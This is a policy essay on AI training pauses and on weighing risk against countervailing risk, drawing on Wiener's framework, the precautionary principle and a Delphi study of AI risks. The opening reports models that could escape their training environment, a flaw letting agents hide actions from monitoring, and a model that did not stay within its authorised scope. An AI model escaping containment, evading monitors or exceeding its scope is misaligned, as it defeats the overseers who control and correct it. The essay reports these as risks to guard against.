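OpenAI could have searched for these flaws without pausing, but its models would have kept training in an environment they could escape, so the pause probably reduced the risk of another breach. METR and Redwood Research separately reported other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs.

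Competitors kept releasing models after OpenAI paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. The Anthropic and Google releases gave OpenAI's customers alternatives. To show that the risk had merely moved, researchers would also need evidence that customers switched and that the other models were at least as dangerous.

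### A delay that outsiders can't see

According to Amodei, Anthropic's November delay came after the company decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and stronger protection against theft than it had at the time. The delay did not follow an incident. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These changes could reduce risk much more than a few days' delay would. But the number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were serious, or whether the next model will be better aligned.

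Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The blog accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept selling new products and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker, the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

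Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model during this period for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company. Lifland estimates how long each rule would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
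|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The delays grow because each generation of models helps build the next. The figures are medians from a forecast with wide uncertainty. They depend on the 14-day rule staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and on the longer rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement. Even so, they suggest that repeated short waits would slow progress far more than postponing one training run.

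### How much slower?

The phrase "pacing the frontier" predates Amodei's proposals. Siegler was already discussing it in August, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links it to an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei uses it to mean slowing the growth of capabilities while training continues. In September he proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

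*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. It also calls for a law requiring risk assessments and outside tests. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities.

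Lifland supports much of this but would go further. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He expects it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead.

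A purely American slowdown would also be difficult by Amodei's own figures. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. They might do so without an agreement if they depend heavily on American models and chips, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls partly for this reason. But neither he nor Lifland can count on China's cooperation. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

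Others object to giving governments and large companies this much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei neglects the danger of a badly behaved regulator, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Rules that apply only near the frontier would spare most start-ups, but they would still burden one that tried to overtake Anthropic. Anthropic also has to please investors, having listed its shares on 19 November. An interest in limiting competition is a good reason to let outsiders decide when a company has met the standard, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

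### Why 2026 can't settle the question

The training pauses of 2026 involved two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and lasted days or weeks. None was long enough to test whether a large jump in capabilities follows a pause or whether developers move abroad. Both companies also changed their security during the pauses, so a later fall in incidents could be due to better security rather than slower development. Competitors might have released the same models on the same dates even if nobody had paused.

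Better records would make the next pause more informative. Before the pause begins, embedded evaluators could write down the planned training date, the faults to repair and the standard for restarting. Afterwards, they could count escapes and other serious incidents per training run, and ask whether competitors changed their schedules. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and says it will extend its delay if its security isn't good enough by January. The evaluators could publish their own judgement of whether the security is good enough.

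## How should a reduced risk be weighed against the new ones?

Governments and developers usually have to choose a measure before anyone knows its full effects. When OpenAI paused its training in September 2026, for example, it could not know how much business it would lose to less careful companies. Wiener proposes in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* that decision-makers choose the option with the largest reduction in the target risk after subtracting the countervailing risk and the cost.

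### Wiener's rule

Suppose a developer can choose among three filters against misuse, with these invented effects in millions of dollars a year.

| Filter | Reduction in target risk | Countervailing risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Moderate | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Narrow | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A developer that followed the doctors' maxim "do no harm" would pick the narrow filter, which prevents the least misuse. One that ignored side effects would pick the strict filter. A requirement to do more good than harm permits all three, so it doesn't help the developer choose. Under Wiener's rule, the developer would pick the moderate filter if all three cost the same. But if the moderate filter cost $80 million a year to run, it would leave society $5 million worse off, even though it removes 16 times as much risk as it adds.

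The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that an agency should ignore many consequences of its decisions, because other agencies would look after the interests it overlooked. Wiener replies that scattered or powerless groups often have nobody to look after their interests. But he accepts Lindblom's point that studying every consequence would take too long. He therefore adds a second part to the rule: minimise the sum of the time and effort spent studying side effects and the harm from mistakes that result from not studying them.

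Suppose a month of research on the moderate filter costs $1 million and delays about $6 million of protection. If the research has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that would otherwise cost $100 million, it saves an average of $10 million and is worthwhile. If a second month has only a 3% chance of finding such a problem, the developer should stop after the first. The calculation changes if the developer holds back the model until the filter is ready, because users then lose a month of access but no one is exposed to an unfiltered model.

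Nobody can know how useful another month of research will be without doing some of it, and deciding how long to deliberate itself takes deliberation. Wiener sees no exact mathematical solution to this problem. He suggests giving decisions to institutions that can study side effects cheaply, and checking whether their early guesses match the findings of later, fuller studies.

### How a better design can reduce both risks

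Graham and Wiener's "risk protection frontier" is a curve on a graph, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. The curve shows the best combinations that current technology allows. Moving along it means giving up some protection against one risk to gain protection against the other.

Airbags are Wiener's main example. By November 1997, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 332 people since 1986 and killed 52 who would otherwise have survived, 49 of them children. A carmaker could move along the curve by making the airbags less powerful, which would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag, which adjusts its force to the speed of the crash or the size of the passenger, could shift the whole curve outward, killing fewer children and saving more adults.

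Surgeons made the same kind of advance in the 1860s. Joseph Lister reported that deaths after amputation at one hospital fell from 45% to 15% after surgeons began using antiseptics. But antiseptics also damaged patients' tissue, so surgeons later began to sterilise their instruments with heat instead. A better design can also have side effects, and it costs money to develop. Some Mercedes cars already had an airbag that adjusted for seat belt use in 1997, but Wiener warns that such devices may be expensive.

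Making a classifier stricter stops more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse fewer requests than the older design, and if they are also harder to break, they have improved this trade-off. A developer should therefore ask what it would take to build a classifier that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds before arguing about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

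### Why institutions overlook side effects

A single decision-maker who felt all the consequences would have no reason to favour one risk over another. But real institutions divide the work among specialists, who can study one problem in more depth and at lower cost but have little incentive to look for effects in someone else's field. Wiener says these effects are also overlooked because people notice some dangers more than others, well-organised groups apply pressure, and analysis takes time and money.

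His evidence comes mainly from hospitals. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, 72% of the injuries caused by treatment did not involve an error by a doctor, and the researchers traced 58% to gaps in hospital procedures. Doctors often prescribed drugs despite a patient's recorded allergy because the information had not reached them. Injury rates ranged from 0.2% to 7.9% of admissions across hospitals, which suggests that better organisation could prevent many injuries, though some hospitals treat sicker patients.

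Side effects can also lead to more rules. Surgery creates a need for anaesthetists, and anaesthesia can cause heart failure, which creates more work for cardiologists. Wiener thinks laws may multiply in a similar way. American bills on chatbots are a small example. They would require age checks to protect children, and then need further rules to protect the data the checks collect. Each addition may be worthwhile, but a legislator who considered both problems at the start might choose a measure that needs less data.

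Wiener proposes a "primary risk manager" in government with the authority to settle conflicts between agencies. The role is modeled on a family doctor, who sends patients to specialists but keeps track of their overall health. This office could check whether a filter that reduces one agency's bioterrorism risk also delays another agency's vaccine research. But it would add another layer of deliberation, so it would be worthwhile only if the benefit of avoiding mistakes outweighed the harm from delay.

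### How often do precautions turn out to be needless?

If regulators often act against dangers that turn out not to exist, people should be more sceptical of new rules. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. It found only four in which regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists high confidence that the risk was not real.

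A later chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists all 88 cases.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
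| The regulation was needless | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three needless regulations were a mass vaccination against swine flu, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count such cases but disputed the criteria. He argued that the reviewers called some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria, he argued, could count needless regulations as responses to real risks. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they remain confident that false alarms are rare.

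The four false alarms can't give a rate of needless regulation, because the 88 cases were critics' examples, not a random sample of rules, and regulators had done nothing in 11 of them. The 32 uncertain cases could also prove to be either real dangers or false alarms. Of the 32 cases with a firm verdict on whether the danger existed, four were false alarms, or one in eight. If the uncertain cases eventually divided in the same proportion, they would add four more false alarms.

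A rule against a real danger can have bad side effects, as airbags did, and the count of false alarms doesn't include them. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, therefore examined alleged cases of rules that created new risks. They judged only a small number to be genuine tradeoffs. In some cases the new risk never appeared, and in many others a safer alternative had been available when regulators decided. Graham and Wiener (2008) published a comment under the same title, Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener replied in *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008).

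The result depends heavily on whether avoidable side effects count. If regulators ban one pesticide and farmers switch to a more dangerous one, the switch harms people even if a safer third pesticide was on sale. Someone judging whether regulators had to choose between two risks would not count this case, while someone measuring what regulation did to people would. Both would agree that regulators should have looked for the third pesticide.

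### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose AI creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A proposed safeguard would cut the chance by 30%, a benefit of $30 million, but would cost users $50 million in fees and lost time. On these figures it isn't worth adopting.

The answer changes if the disaster is somewhat more likely. The safeguard breaks even at a yearly chance of 1 in 600, where 30% of the expected loss equals $50 million.

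| Yearly chance of disaster | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $300 million | $250 million |
| 1 in 600 | $50 million | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 million | −$20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3 million | −$47 million |

Side effects raise the break-even point. If the safeguard also created new risks valued at $20 million a year, the chance of disaster would have to be about 1 in 430 for the safeguard to break even. But experts can easily disagree by a factor of ten or a hundred about the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and that disagreement matters far more than a careful estimate of the side effects.

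*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. Over three rounds in late 2025, they estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as usual. When they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and their estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to about 7%. Even so, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

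A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. If the disaster in the example had that chance, a further safeguard that cut it by 30% would be worth about six times its cost. But there are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71% even after mitigation. The study did not estimate this combined chance, and the risks probably overlap, which would make it lower.

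Forecasting tournaments have estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, well below the 0.83% over five years at which the safeguard breaks even. However, one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. Such an event would cost far more than $100 billion, so a safeguard against it could be worthwhile at a much lower probability.

A decision-maker who can't tell which estimate is right can average them. If she thinks yearly chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 200. The safeguard's expected benefit is then about $150 million, so she should adopt it. She should also pay for research, because if it showed that the lower figure was right, she could drop the safeguard and save $47 million a year. But waiting a year for the answer before adopting the safeguard would lose about $100 million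 in expected net benefit.

The Delphi study helps less with estimating the new risks that interventions create. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have. Each expert may also have imagined a different set of "pragmatic" measures.

### Precaution and irreversible harm

Some people reject this kind of calculation when the danger is great and the probabilities are guesses. They prefer the precautionary principle. European ministers endorsed a mild version in 1990, declaring that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under a strict version that a group of environmentalists adopted in 1998, anyone who proposes a potentially harmful activity must prove it safe.

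Sunstein (2002) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strict version of the principle gives no guidance, because inaction carries risks as well. Applied to an AI model that can find software flaws, it would forbid releasing the model, since criminals might use it, and also forbid withholding it, since hospitals might stay exposed to flaws it could have found. It would also forbid a filter that blocked some defenders. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to work only because people look at some risks and neglect others. For example, they notice losses more than missed gains, and new dangers more than familiar ones.

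Sunstein's objection doesn't defeat the mild version. He accepts that it makes sense to pay for protection against a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. But the mild version doesn't specify how much to pay. Under it, the decision-maker in the example shouldn't reject the safeguard merely because the 1-in-1,000 figure is uncertain, and she still has to decide whether $50 million is too much.

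An analyst who makes cautious estimates can also end up recommending a measure that increases the total risk, by assuming the worst about the target risk and ignoring the side effects. Wiener therefore wants analysts to be equally cautious about both.

Giving extra weight to irreversible harm is a more precise way to be careful. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the safeguard becomes worthwhile if each dollar of irreversible loss counts for at least $1.67 of ordinary cost. The best reason for such a weight is that people who later learn they were wrong can repeal a bad rule and recover, but can't undo a permanent loss. The weight is unjustified if the $100 billion already includes the value of what people could never recover, because that value would be counted twice. The weight should also apply to the intervention's own permanent effects, such as a patient's death because a filter delayed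 treatment, but not to temporary ones, such as a fee that users pay for a year.

### Who bears the new risk?

An intervention can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair. Passenger airbags killed children who had no say in the risk, while many of the adults they saved had chosen not to wear a seat belt. Wiener argues that governments may owe special concern to people who bear a new risk involuntarily and have little political influence. In the Harvard study, treatment injured a larger share of patients who were old, uninsured or in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods.

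Giving such people extra weight doesn't always reverse a decision. If a child killed by an airbag loses 70 years of life and an adult saved by one gains 40, the child's death counts as 1.75 adult deaths. Passenger airbags would do more harm than good only if a child's death counted as nearly seven adult deaths, assuming that everyone saved was an adult. But even a modest extra weight strengthens the case for a safer design, or for a rule that children sit in the back, which France and Germany had already introduced.

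Experts in the Delphi study judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable to almost all the AI risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments. The people who choose a safeguard may therefore not be the ones who suffer its side effects. For example, a safeguard might bring society a net gain of $250 million but put $20 million of extra work on volunteer software maintainers. The gain is large enough to compensate them, but they receive nothing unless someone makes the developers or the government pay.

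Money can compensate for extra work but not for a death, so the people at risk should have a say before the decision is made. Supporters of regulation also have a practical reason to consider side effects. Wiener warns that neglecting them makes people distrust the whole system and invites a clumsy backlash against useful rules.

### Trials, monitoring and expiry dates

Hansen and Tickner recommend designing decisions so that regulators can change them as evidence arrives. In two of the four false alarms they describe, officials changed course at very different speeds. In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the entire population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By mid-December, health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the officials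 suspended the programme after about 40 million vaccinations. By contrast, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiation of spices until 1983.

The government could also have limited the damage in advance. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long. In a real epidemic it might have, but the committee never properly discussed the option at its formal meeting.

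A developer could test the $50 million safeguard on a random half of its users for a month. If the disaster chance is 1 in 1,000, leaving the other half unprotected gives up only about $1.25 million of expected benefit. The developer would learn how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks and how many users leave. To learn whether attackers had moved to another company's model, it would also need to share information with its competitors.

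No trial could show whether the safeguard prevents the disaster. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for five years is about 99.5% without the safeguard and 99.65% with it. But the safeguard's drawbacks appear every month. An expiry date forces legislators to re-examine a rule, but they may let a good one lapse because they can see its drawbacks and not its benefits. Companies may also invest less in complying with a rule they expect to disappear.

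Expiry dates therefore suit measures that have large, visible drawbacks and weak evidence that they work, provided people could repair the harm if the rule lapsed. For irreversible harms, a scheduled review is safer because the rule stays in force until someone decides to change it. In both cases, legislators should decide what evidence they will use to judge the rule before it takes effect. They could count near misses and attempted attacks as well as complaints from blocked users, and give the review to people who did not design the rule.
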